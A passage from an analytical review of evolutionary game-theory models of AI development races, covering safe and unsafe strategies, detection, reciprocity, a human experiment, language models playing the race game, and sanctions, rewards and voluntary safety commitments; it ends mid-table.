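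To see how long that run is, take p_r = 0.8 and the settings that Han and colleagues use for the short race: 100 teams, β = 0.1, B/W = 100 and p_fo = 0.5. With the round payoffs included, AS earns 51 against AS and 1.8 against AU, while AU earns 30.24 and 15.3. One safe team among 99 unsafe ones earns 1.8, and its rivals earn about 15.5 on average. With k safe teams, AS leads AU by

(34.26k − 1,385.7)/99,

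which is negative until there are 41 safe teams.

The largest term in the sum that gives the fixation probability is the one at the tipping point. The deficits from k = 1 to k = 40 add up to 276. Multiplying by β gives 27.6, so this term is exp(27.6), or about 10¹². The neighbouring terms follow a bell curve, for which Traulsen and Hauert give a closed formula, and the whole sum is about 13 times the largest term. One safe newcomer therefore converts the population with a probability of about 8 × 10⁻¹⁴, or one in 13 trillion. If only the prize counted, the probability would be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶.

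The next table repeats the estimate for other risks. The last column assumes that each team reviews its policy once a month and that one review in a thousand is an experiment.

| p_r | Safe teams needed before AS earns more | Chance that one AS team takes over | Average wait for an unsafe industry to become safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 41 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 22 trillion years |
| 0.85 | 27 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 9 million years |
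| 0.90 | 16 | 0.0009 | 1,800 years |
| 0.95 | 6 | 0.05 | 30 years |

In all four rows, the population spends more than 99.99999% of its time at universal safety in the stationary distribution calculated for AS and AU alone, so a chart of long-run frequencies would show no difference between the rows. Yet an unsafe industry would plausibly reform itself at a setback risk of 95% and would never do so at 80%.

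The prediction is more useful for a new industry, where teams have no established strategies. Han has the teams choose their first strategies at random. Two-thirds of them then start as AS or CS, well above the tipping point at p_r = 0.8, and imitation soon makes the whole population safe. So in the upper zone the model predicts that a new industry will tend to become safe, while one that is already unsafe will stay unsafe. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, reached a similar conclusion about coordination games: when everyone in a large population is equally likely to meet everyone else, how people play depends largely on history.

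The barrier is again very sensitive to β. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the chance of a takeover at p_r = 0.8 to about one in 670. In a large population, the barrier disappears once experiments make up about 16% of decisions.

With ten teams and β = 0.1, the chance is about one in 190, but an unsafe newcomer among nine safe teams is then almost equally likely to take over, so the industry is safe only about half of the time. The boundary itself depends on the number of teams. Using the exact inequality for Z actors, AS is the more common strategy in a short race when

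p_r > 1 − (Z − 2)/[(3Z − 2)s].

At s = 1.5 this is 0.78 for 100 teams, 0.81 for ten and 0.85 for five.

The barrier comes almost entirely from the zero in the payoff table. A safe team gets nothing against an unsafe one, even if the unsafe team then suffers a setback. A payoff of zero makes sense if the setback is a disaster that discredits the technology or leads governments to ban it. If the setback is a failed product that customers abandon, the safe team should take over the market.

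If it does, AS wins the prize against AU with probability p_r, and two unsafe teams earn (1 − p_r²)s/2 each, since a lone survivor takes everything. At p_r = 0.8, a lone safe team would earn 0.8 and its unsafe rivals about 0.27, so safe development would spread even from a single team. The dilemma zone, defined by the same two criteria, would shrink from 0.33–0.78 to 0.58–0.59.

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 review, also questions this assumption. It points out that existing models concentrate on winner-takes-all races, although advanced AI may allow several solutions to coexist. If a safe team kept even a quarter of the prize against an unsafe one, a lone safe team would earn more than its rivals at any risk above 0.67. A regulator would therefore learn more from evidence on what happens to competitors when a company has a serious AI accident than from a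 better estimate of β.

### Long races

In a long race the prize is too distant to matter, and teams compete for the income of each round. Universal safety then pays better than universal unsafety when

p_r > 1 − (b − 2c)/[b(1 − p_fo²)].

The boundary now depends on p_fo, the probability that unsafe play is detected, and no longer on the speed advantage. With b = 4 and c = 1, the boundary is 0.50 when p_fo is 0 and 0.33 when p_fo is 0.5. Once p_fo exceeds 0.71, safety pays better at any level of risk.

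Detection has an even larger effect on which strategy imitation favours:

| p_fo | Safety pays better for all above | AS is risk-dominant over AU above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 |

Without detection, the familiar dilemma arises, at least between these two strategies, because imitation favours AU at risks where safety would give a higher payoff. In the other two rows the dilemma is reversed. At p_fo = 0.5 and p_r = 0.2, for example, imitation favours AS even though the payoff per round is 1.2 when all teams are unsafe and 1 when all are safe. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking here and that less monitoring would raise welfare.

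They find a second region of excessive caution at intermediate risk and low detection, which depends on CS. According to the preprint's formulas, CS is risk-dominant over AU above a risk of 0.25 when p_fo is 0. But the formulas leave the setback risk out of CS's payoff against an AU team. Under the model's rules, CS plays Unsafe against AU in every round after the first, so it should run nearly the full risk. Multiplying CS's payoff against AU by 1 − p_r moves the boundary to 0.50, exactly where safety starts to give everyone a higher payoff, and the second region disappears. The first region remains because it doesn't depend on CS.

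The case for less monitoring also reflects how detection works in the model. When inspectors catch an unsafe team, its product earns nothing for that round, which lowers the developers' income. The model counts no benefit from the harm that inspectors prevent, so monitoring can raise welfare only by changing which strategy wins.

Whether a race counts as long depends on the model's parameters and on how long a round lasts, which the model doesn't fix. With p_r = 0.6 and p_fo = 0.1, AS becomes risk-dominant once the race exceeds about 22,000 rounds. In *A regulation dilemma in Artificial Intelligence development* (2021), Han, Santos and colleagues expected that AI able to do anything humans do would probably take very long to develop, which would make the race for it long. That expectation has held up poorly. In Gan's baseline scenario, three racing laboratories go from AI that automates machine-learning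 engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field within 18 months. The scenario is an illustration, not a forecast, but a prize that close and that large would put the leading companies in a short race. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022) argue that the races due to end soonest are the most important to regulate.

### More competitors

When N teams enter the same race, safe teams win the prize only if all N are safe, and each then gets 1/N of it. If k teams are safe and the rest are not, the unsafe ones split the prize N − k ways. Risk dominance now compares payoffs added up over every possible make-up of the group. For AS the sum is just 1/N. For AU it is

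(1 − p_r)s·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N).

Writing H_N for the sum in the last bracket, AS is risk-dominant above p_r = 1 − 1/(N·H_N·s). The point at which safety pays better for everyone stays at 1 − 1/s, because all-safe and all-unsafe groups both split the prize equally. For s = 1.5:

| Teams in the race | Safety pays better for all above | AS is risk-dominant above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
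| 5 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.98 |

With ten competing teams, imitation favours safety only if cutting corners is almost certain to ruin the team that does it. Han and colleagues explain that a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, which is enough to take the prize from all the safe ones.

Gan finds the same tendency among laboratories that optimise, so it is less likely to be a by-product of imitation. If the total hazard at a given research effort doesn't depend on the number of laboratories, each one races harder as that number grows. If each additional laboratory adds its own hazard, individual laboratories may slow down, but total risk still rises in the calibrated cases.

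In long races, extra competitors enlarge the zone in which more risk-taking would raise the teams' collective payoff in the model. The teams share a fixed market b, but each safe team bears the full cost c, so each earns b/N − c when all are safe. With b = 6, c = 1 and no detection, universal safety gives a higher payoff when the risk is above 0.33 for two teams, and above 0.83 for five. This effect follows from the fixed market and would weaken if new entrants brought in new customers.

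### When a setback also hits the rival

So far, a setback has ruined only the team that caused it. Han and colleagues also consider setbacks that destroy a share γ of a safe rival's payoff, where γ runs from 0 to 1. In the short race this doesn't move the boundaries, because a safe team already gets almost nothing against an unsafe one.

In the long race, shared setbacks make safety less attractive because being careful no longer protects a team's income. With no detection and γ = 1, AS is risk-dominant over AU only when the risk exceeds 0.74, up from 0.64. Han and colleagues argue that the spread of unsafe play in this regime improves welfare because it allows more beneficial innovation where teams had been too cautious.

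Their version leaves out the danger that two unsafe teams pose to each other. Each AU team in an unsafe pair still survives with probability 1 − p_r. If either team's setback ruined both, and setbacks were independent, each would survive with probability (1 − p_r)². In the short race at s = 1.5, two safe teams would then each get a higher payoff than two unsafe teams above a risk of 0.18 instead of 0.33, and AS would be risk-dominant above 0.71 instead of 0.78. So the claim that shared setbacks leave the short race unchanged holds only if an unsafe team's setback can ruin a safe rival but not an unsafe one.

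Even so, this correction barely helps safety to spread. Most of the added danger lowers what unsafe teams earn together, and no single team can avoid it by changing its own conduct. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes an extreme form of the problem. In its 2025 model of when to deploy advanced AI, a catastrophe hits all competitors equally, whoever causes it. The loss therefore cancels out when each competitor compares its options, so making the catastrophe larger does not deter anyone.

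### Whose welfare?

Han and colleagues define social welfare as the average payoff in a population made up only of developers. Reporting welfare at all is a strength, since models of outside intervention largely overlook it, according to *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026). But this measure leaves out users who benefit from earlier products and people harmed by a failure.

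The omission matters because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, many potential harms from AI affect third parties, so companies may invest too little in preventing them. The report's example is intimate imagery made with AI without the consent of the people shown, who suffer harm that the developer doesn't.

Adding outsiders to the short race is simple. Suppose that whenever a setback costs an unsafe team its payoff, people outside the race lose h times as much. The average payoff in an unsafe population, net of this harm, is (s/2)·[(1 − p_r) − h·p_r], compared with 1/2 in a safe one. Universal safety is then better for society when

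**p_r > (1 − 1/s)/(1 + h).**

At s = 1.5, this boundary is 0.33 if outsiders lose nothing, 0.17 if they lose as much as the team, and 0.03 if they lose nine times as much. The boundary at which imitation starts to favour safety stays at 0.78, because developers imitate each other based on their own payoffs, which don't include outsiders' losses. Harm to outsiders can therefore turn most of the innovation zone into dilemma zone, where Han and colleagues call for regulation.

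Outsiders also gain from AI. If users gain g times what developers earn, and gain it sooner when development is faster, the boundary becomes (1 − 1/s)(1 + g)/(1 + g + h). When g and h are both 9, the boundary is 0.18. Benefits to users therefore restore part of the innovation zone, but the original boundary returns only if the harm to outsiders is negligible compared with the benefits.

The advice to encourage risk-taking in long races is just as fragile. In the example with p_fo = 0.5 and p_r = 0.2, unsafe teams earned 1.2 per round and safe teams earned 1. Each unsafe team loses an expected 0.3 to setbacks, so universal safety becomes better for society once outsiders lose more than two-thirds of what the team loses.

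Gan is more explicit about the limits of such a measure, and doesn't call the common pace that maximises the laboratories' joint payoff a social optimum, because that payoff omits consumers and any losses beyond the laboratories' own stakes. In the baseline scenario, racing carries a 75% probability of catastrophe, while the joint-payoff pace takes 69 months and reduces the probability to about 4%. Laboratories that considered only their collective interest would therefore already slow down a great deal, and counting losses to everyone else would strengthen the case for slowing down.

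A regulator who follows the zones also needs to know p_r and s, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that such data usually don't exist early in a technology's development. The model can show how much this lack of data matters. Suppose the regulator considers every value of p_r from 0 to 1 equally likely, s is 1.5, and enforcement is free. In the short race, developers earn 0.47 on average (in multiples of B/W) if the regulator does nothing and the population reaches its long-run state. They earn 0.50 if the regulator requires safety everywhere, and 0.54 if it knows p_r and intervenes only in the dilemma zone. At s = 2, doing nothing yields 0.57, more than the blanket rule, which still yields 0.50. But if each setback causes outsiders a loss equal to the team's, doing nothing yields 0.24 at s = 1.5 and 0.22 at s = 2, less than half of what the blanket rule yields.

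## Conditional strategies, and tests with people and language models

A developer can switch between safe and unsafe work during the race. A Conditionally Safe (CS) developer starts safe and then copies its rival, like a tit-for-tat player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation in that game because a defector can exploit it only once.

### Half a step behind

In a short race, being exploited once is enough to lose the prize. If a CS team races an Always Unsafe (AU) team and the speed advantage is 1.5, the AU team moves 1.5 steps in the first round and the CS team moves one. After that, both move 1.5 steps a round, so the CS team stays half a step behind until the AU team finishes and wins the whole prize.

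One example is the short race with 100 steps, a prize of 10,000, a detection probability of 0.5 and a setback risk of 0.6. By the formulas of Han and colleagues, CS earns about 1.5 per round against AU, while two AU teams playing each other earn 30.6 each. Retaliation doesn't hurt the AU team either, because inspectors sometimes catch the retaliating team, and its rival then gets the whole market. AU earns 60.6 against CS and 60.5 against Always Safe (AS).

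CS is therefore risk-dominant over AU only when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 0.78, which is the same threshold as for AS. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), which models the same race, also finds that adding a conditional strategy doesn't make safe outcomes more common, and notes that this differs from ordinary models of reciprocity.

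This result depends on a tiny lead being worth the whole prize. Suppose that finishing half a step behind counted as a tie. In multiples of B/W, CS and AU would then each earn about (1 − p_r)s/2 against the other, and CS would be risk-dominant when

1/2 + (1 − p_r)s/2 > (1 − p_r)s, which gives p_r > 1 − 1/s.

That is the boundary above which safety gives everyone a higher payoff, 0.33 in this example, so the dilemma zone would disappear. Reciprocity can work even when the prize is large and close, if the careful team responds before its rival's lead becomes decisive. In the model, CS responds after one round out of about 67, but a developer that takes a year to discover its rival's shortcuts would be much further behind.

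### Where copying the rival helps

In a long race, the prize matters little compared with income per round, so falling half a step behind makes little difference. With b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and no detection, AS earns 0.6 per round against AU, which earns 2.4 before setbacks. When CS faces AU, both teams earn 2 per round before setbacks from the second round on. Retaliation thus recovers the lost market share and lowers the unsafe team's income.

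The next table gives the setback risk above which each strategy is risk-dominant over AU. The last column applies the setback risk to CS when it retaliates, which the preprint's formulas don't do.

| Chance of detection | AS | CS, as printed | CS, with its own setback risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

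CS widens the range of conditions that favour safety only if detection is weak. When inspectors often catch unsafe teams, an AS team serves the whole market each time its rival is caught, while a CS team loses that advantage by retaliating. AS has the wider range once detection exceeds about 38% by the printed formulas, or about 18% if CS bears its own risk.

CS also makes it easier for an unsafe industry to change. With 100 teams, no detection and a setback risk of 0.6, AS earns more than AU only once 85 teams play it. A lone CS team earns practically the same as the unsafe teams around it, and CS pulls ahead as soon as there are two. With β = 0.1 and rare mutation, the long-run results for a very long race are:

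| Strategies available | Share of time that all teams are AU |
|---|---|
| AS and AU | 69% |
| CS and AU | 27% |
| AS, CS and AU | 29% |

When all three strategies are present, the population cycles between them. AS and CS behave identically when AU is absent, so a single AS newcomer among 99 CS teams takes over by drift alone with a probability of 0.01. After that, no team retaliates, and an unsafe newcomer's chance of taking over rises from 0.005 to 0.012. In this example, 60% of the returns to all AU start from an all-AS population, although CS is the more common of the two safe strategies.

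*Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection* (Lorens Imhof, Drew Fudenberg and Martin Nowak, 2005) described the same cycle for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which populations moved from defection to tit-for-tat, then to unconditional cooperation and back to defection. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* cites simulations by García and van Veelen in which a harmless-looking newcomer of this kind made possible more than 80% of transitions in populations above 500. An industry can therefore lose its safeguards while everyone in it still behaves well, because nobody has had to retaliate for a long time.

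With more than two teams, CS plays Safe only if every team played Safe in the previous round, so one unsafe team makes all the others unsafe. For b = 6, c = 1 and no detection, CS is risk-dominant under the printed formula when the risk is above 0.17, whatever the number of teams. But that formula omits the setback risk. Including it raises the threshold to 0.33 for two teams and 0.83 for five, so reciprocity becomes much less useful as competitors are added.

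### A race between people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race like this. They recruited participants online and paired them at random, each playing a company. In every round both chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5. The round payoffs were those of the race model without detection:

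| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, the race had a 0.2 probability of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and in a tie each player won half of that. A winner risked losing everything, with a probability equal to the maximum risk times the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. A loser faced no such risk and kept their round payoffs. Participants could see both players' progress, earnings, accumulated risk and last moves.

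Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered a comparison between maximum risks of 60% and 90%. With these payoffs, AS would be risk-dominant above 66% if AS and AU were the only strategies, so the theory predicts a change in behaviour between the two levels. They found no difference (t = −0.01). From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time at 60% risk and 56.4% at 90%. The sample is large enough to rule out a difference much larger than six or seven points, but not a small one.

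The second hypothesis was that people who tolerate more risk would play Unsafe more often. Before the race, participants chose one of six gambles, which ranged from a sure payment to a wide spread of possible payments. The gamble they chose did not significantly predict how they raced.

The researchers added the 10% treatment after seeing that behaviour didn't fit the original model. Its participants chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, significantly more often than those in the other two treatments in simple tests (p = 0.027 and 0.016). But those tests treat the two members of a pair as independent, although each reacts to the other. The new treatment also ran months later with a different mix of people, 69% of whom came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% treatment. The differences between treatments are no longer significant in regressions that account for pairing and nationality.

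What did predict behaviour, in analyses that the researchers had not preregistered, was the course of the race. Their main regression uses 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. The estimates from its fullest version are:

| Predictor of playing Unsafe | Coefficient (standard error) | Effect on the odds (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Rival played Unsafe last round | 0.607 (0.192) | ×1.8 (1.3 to 2.7) |
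| One more step ahead | −0.296 (0.149) | ×0.74 (0.56 to 1.00) |
| Own first move was Unsafe | 0.217 (0.116) | ×1.2 (0.99 to 1.6) |
| Own last move was Unsafe | −0.193 (0.192) | ×0.8 (0.6 to 1.2) |
| Maximum risk 60% instead of 10% | −0.132 (0.180) | ×0.9 (0.6 to 1.2) |
| Maximum risk 90% instead of 10% | −0.191 (0.155) | ×0.8 (0.6 to 1.1) |

The response to the rival's last move is the best-supported finding. It appears in every version of this regression, and CS-like play would produce it. The effect is weaker in the preregistered type of model, which gives each pair its own baseline. In that model, its coefficient is 0.282 (standard error 0.148), just short of significance, and the strongest predictor is the participant's own last move, with a coefficient of −0.620. But participants were paired at random, so a pair that was unsafe throughout may have become so because its members reacted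 to each other. In that case, the baseline absorbs part of the effect. The true size of the effect probably lies between the two estimates.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. The coefficient of −0.296 for being ahead applies only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. If both chose Unsafe, the estimates add up to about +0.2, so the player in front is slightly more likely to play Unsafe again. Without the interaction terms, the coefficient for being ahead is 0.065, with a standard error of 0.067. People who fell behind were therefore more likely to play Unsafe after a round in which both players chose Safe, but the data don't show that falling behind made them more likely to play Unsafe in general.

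Fernández Domingos and Han warn that none of these coefficients measures a causal effect, because each move depends on everything that happened before it. The most complete regression also explains little of the variation in individual choices, with a pseudo-R² of 0.04.

### A strategy that starts unsafe

To interpret these results, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model with four strategies: AS, AU, CS and Conditionally Antisocial Safe (CAS). CAS starts with Unsafe and then copies the rival's last move.

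CAS exploits AS players more efficiently than AU does. Against AS, it plays Unsafe only once, takes a half-step lead and keeps it, so it wins the prize with almost no accumulated risk. Even at a maximum risk of 90%, it earns about 97 units on average, compared with 59 for an AS player facing another AS player. AS is therefore not an equilibrium in this game at any of the three risk levels. When two CAS players meet, however, both play Unsafe for the whole race.

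The next table compares the model's predictions at β = 2 and μ = 0.02 with what participants did from the second round on. The predicted rates are from a reconstruction of the model in Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), *Humans Are More Diverse*.

| Maximum risk | Most common strategy in the model | Unsafe play predicted | Unsafe play observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | AU | 99.2% | 64.0% |
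| 60% | CAS | 98.0% | 55.8% |
| 90% | CS | 1.9% | 56.4% |

The switch to CS at 90% depends on the rule that only winners can suffer a setback. Against AU, a CS player stays half a step behind, loses the prize and keeps about 16.6 units without any risk. Two AU players earn only 6.8 each, because they always tie and both face the full risk of a setback. CS can therefore spread through an unsafe population because its players avoid the risk by deliberately losing. If losers could also suffer setbacks, CS would earn only about 3.3 against AU, and a population of only AU players would be an equilibrium at 90% too. Real developers that cut corners can have accidents even when they trail, so CS may be able to displace unsafe strategies only in the laboratory.

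With strong selection, the model predicts a drop of 96 percentage points between the two higher risks, but participants showed no drop. The model fit much better when the researchers set μ to 0.05 and lowered β to 0.01. At that β, an actor has a 0.525 probability of copying someone who earned 10 units more, and a 0.73 probability of copying someone who earned 100 units more, which is the entire prize. With these settings, several strategies coexist at every risk level, and the model predicts only small differences between treatments.

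This fit confirms very little, because a model with almost no selection would come close to these data anyway. With no selection (β = 0), all four strategies would be equally common on average. Swapping Safe and Unsafe turns AS into AU and CS into CAS, so by symmetry exactly half of all moves would be Unsafe. The observed rates are only 6 to 14 percentage points higher. The model also has to explain only three numbers, two of them almost identical, and the strategies, the mutation rate and β were chosen with the data in view. The third treatment was a response to the first two, although the revised model did predict that a lower risk would produce a clearer difference.

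The four strategies also respond only to the rival's last move, so falling behind does not change how a player acts. Fernández Domingos and Han treat CS and CAS as rough stand-ins for people who do react to their position in the race. A stronger test would be to fix β and μ at the fitted values, predict the result of a new treatment and then run that treatment. A treatment in which losers can suffer setbacks would be a good choice, because it changes the model's predictions at high risk without changing the race for the prize.

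In this experiment, the fitted β describes how closely behaviour tracks payoffs. It doesn't measure a rate of copying, because each participant played one race against one rival and never had the chance to adopt the strategy of a more successful player from another pair. The value can still be compared with the 0.1 that Han and colleagues assumed for the short race, where payoffs are of a similar size. In the example with 100 teams and a setback risk of 80%, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the expected wait for an unsafe industry to become safe from 22 trillion years to about 1,100 years. Predictions about lock-in therefore depend heavily on β, and this experiment gives a very different value from the customary one.

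### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had language models play the same game. The main two-player comparison used seven models: two small OpenAI models, three Gemini Flash and Flash-Lite models from Google, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In each round, a model received a description of the race so far and replied with a move, and separate software computed progress and payoffs.

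A valid move doesn't prove that a model understands the race, so the researchers first tested comprehension with 685 answers to questions about the game. They ran this test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that is not one of the seven:

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Looking up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recalling a rule | 97.4% |
| Scoring a finished race | 53.3% |
| Reconstructing the current state | 37.0% |
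| Updating the state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculating an expected payoff | 16.7% |

Qwen could recall the rules but couldn't keep track of a race. Supplying verified arithmetic raised its overall accuracy from 52.1% to 75.6%. Its moves also depended on wording that should make no difference. The researchers replaced "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q and told the story of the race in several ways. Changing the story affected the model's moves in six comparisons when P meant Safe, but in none when Q did. The model also failed the comprehension test for this version, so its moves there aren't evidence about strategy. Nobody has published the same checks for the seven main models, so their results need to be read with caution, although the larger models may well do better.

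The seven models differed enormously. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, while the Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. The human figure was 56%. They also reacted differently to risk, as the rates for whole races show for the five models with published figures:

| Maximum risk | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
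|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 83.8% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 60% | 80.1% | 72.3% | 70.8% | 49.6% | 15.1% |
| 90% | 69.9% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

Claude Opus 5 reacted most sharply, playing Unsafe in nearly every round at low risk and almost never at high risk.

A model can match the human average without choosing the way people do. GPT-5.4-nano's overall rate is within two points of the human one, but the rival's last move accounts for only 7% of the predictive weight in a statistical model of its choices, against 48% for people. Claude Sonnet 5 is much safer than people on average, yet its choices depend on the rival's last move about as much as people's do (51%). People were also more varied. Pham and colleagues sorted every player's first five rounds into eleven common patterns. Human players appeared in all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three.

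Instructions affected the models' play far more than risk tolerance affected people's. Describing a company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Anyone who uses such agents to forecast how companies will race could get very different answers by changing that description.

For races with three to five players, the study has data only on the two OpenAI models:

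| Players in the race | Unsafe play by GPT-5.4-nano | Unsafe play by GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83.7% | 16.2% |
| 4 | 87.0% | 26.8% |
| 5 | 84.0% | 21.9% |

Neither language model became steadily less safe as competitors were added, although the race model suggests they would. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because adding players also changed the round payoffs and prompt length, and each combination of model, risk and group size had only ten races.

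The effect of falling behind is also hard to isolate in these races. Without a description of its executive, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe in 33% of its moves when it was last and 20% when it was leading. With a risk-seeking description, the order reversed, to 50% when last and 63% when leading. The researchers suspect that this happened because Unsafe moves put a company in the lead, so the leaders are mostly companies already inclined to play Unsafe. The same problem affects the human data, where winners played Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers.

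Pham and colleagues compare the language models' play with the four-strategy evolutionary model but do not treat the comparison as a test of that model. The evolutionary model predicts how common each strategy becomes after many actors have copied one another. The language models in the study do not copy strategies. Sixty records of GPT-5-nano's play are samples from one fixed system, and a strategy that earns more in one race is no more likely to appear in the next. Running more races would give a more precise estimate of how GPT-5-nano plays but would not bring the sample closer to a stationary distribution.

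*Not a Monolith* (2026) enters strategies from the language models of four Chinese laboratories in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, groups them as aggressive, cooperative or neutral, and runs a Moran process on populations of twelve to see which group takes over. Because the experimenters impose the selection, the results can show which strategies would spread if agents copied the more successful ones, but not whether agents, or the companies that deploy them, would do so.

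## Sanctions, rewards and voluntary commitments

In a short race, copying a rival's last move comes too late to protect a safe developer. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* therefore adds two strategies for safe developers, punishing unsafe rivals and rewarding safe ones. Both change how fast developers move, because speed determines who wins the prize.

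### Slowing an unsafe rival

The punishing strategy, PS, always plays Safe. If its rival played Unsafe in the previous round, PS cuts the rival's speed by v but also its own by u. The punishment could be reporting misconduct to the authorities or the press, or refusing to share research. Against a safe rival, PS behaves like AS and earns the same.

Suppose first that an AU developer still beats PS to the prize. PS then earns almost nothing, as AS would. But AU needs about W/(s − v) rounds to win instead of W/s, so its average payoff per round falls from (1 − p_r)s to (1 − p_r)(s − v), in multiples of B/W. PS is risk-dominant over AU when 1/2 exceeds (1 − p_r)(s − v) + (1 − p_r)s/2, which gives

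**p_r > 1 − 1/(3s − 2v).**

*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* derives this condition for u = v, in terms of the number of rounds r that the slowed race lasts. Its final formula contains 2Wr, although the line before it implies 2W/r. The paper then wrongly concludes that a shorter race helps PS, when in fact a longer race does.

With s = 1.5 and v = 1, the boundary falls from 0.78 to 0.60. It falls only because payoffs are averaged per round. If there is only one prize, AU collects the same amount a little later, and a sanction of this size achieves nothing.

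A sanction that stops both developers' progress works better. Neither wins the prize, and PS is risk-dominant above 1 − 1/s, a range that covers the whole dilemma zone. A punishment that hurts the punisher as much as its target can therefore make an industry safer, whereas in ordinary social dilemmas punishment promotes cooperation only if it hurts the punisher much less than its target.

The third possibility is that the sanction lets PS overtake. This happens when v − u is greater than s − 1 and PS keeps moving. PS then wins the prize at speed 1 − u and AU gets nothing, so the condition becomes

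**p_r > 1 − (3 − 2u)/s.**

Since u is below 1, this boundary is always lower than 1 − 1/s, the point where safety starts to give all developers a higher payoff. A sanction strong enough to let the punisher win the race therefore always makes safety spread in part of the innovation zone too. The researchers call this over-regulation.

For example, let u = 0.3, v = 1 and the setback risk be 0.2. Two unsafe developers earn 0.6 each, but an unsafe developer that meets a punisher earns nothing, while the punisher earns 0.7. Punishers take over, and then earn only 0.5 each because there are no unsafe developers left to overtake. This leaves developers worse off than before, but not necessarily society. If each setback harms outsiders as much as it harms the developer, universal safety is better for society whenever the risk is above 0.17, so the same sanction is no longer over-regulation.

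Overtaking also makes it possible for safety to spread through an unsafe industry. A lone AS developer among unsafe rivals earns nothing, whereas a lone PS developer in this example earns more than its rivals at any risk above 7%. But it must cut a competitor's speed by two-thirds while giving up less than a third of its own. Reporting a rival to the press will rarely do that. Methods that would, such as cyberattacks, are just as available to unsafe developers, but the model lets only safe developers interfere with their rivals.

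### Speeding up a safe rival

The rewarding strategy, RS, also always plays Safe. It raises the speed of a safe rival by v and lowers its own by u, for instance by lending staff or sharing knowledge. Two RS developers reward each other and both move at 1 + v − u. RS is risk-dominant over AU when

**p_r > 1 − (1 + v − u)/(3s).**

A reward therefore helps only if it adds more speed than it costs. The next table gives the risk above which each strategy is risk-dominant over AU at s = 1.5, where the boundary for AS is 0.78:

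| Own speed lost (u) | Change in rival's speed (v) | Punishing (PS) | Rewarding (RS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.62 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

These boundaries compare each strategy with AU alone. The paper's simulations also include AS, and their results differ by zone:

- In the compliance zone, neither incentive changes the outcome, because developers are already safe.
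- In the dilemma zone, punishment reduces unsafe play at least as much as reward does, except where rewards are expensive to give but add far more speed than they cost.
- In the innovation zone, rewards leave risk-taking alone, while cheap and powerful punishment suppresses it.

The paper concludes that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how risky a technology is, and that sanctions suit technologies known to be dangerous, such as new aircraft and medical products.

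In an unsafe industry, however, a lone RS developer has nobody to reward, so it earns no more than a lone AS developer, and the barrier to becoming safe remains. Rewarders are also easy to exploit, because an AS developer accepts the extra speed, gives none back and wins the whole prize. With u = 0.3 and v = 1, two rewarders would earn 0.85 each, more than two unsafe developers could earn even with no risk of a setback (0.75). But AS displaces RS before an industry can benefit from this for long, and in the dilemma and innovation zones AU can then displace AS. Rewards therefore do no harm in the innovation zone. When the simulations include both PS and RS, PS also displaces RS, and the results are much like those for punishment alone.

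### Promising first

Avoiding over-regulation seems to require a regulator that knows the setback risk and the speed advantage in advance. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) look for a way around this requirement in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. Before the race, each developer can offer to pledge to play Safe in every round. The pledge takes effect only if both developers agree. A developer that refuses can play Unsafe without punishment, but if one pledges and then plays Unsafe, its rival or an outside institution can slow it by v. Pledging reduces a developer's payoff by ε per round.

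The model has five strategies:

| Strategy | Offers to pledge? | If the pledge takes effect | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| AS-in | Yes | Safe, never punishes | Unsafe |
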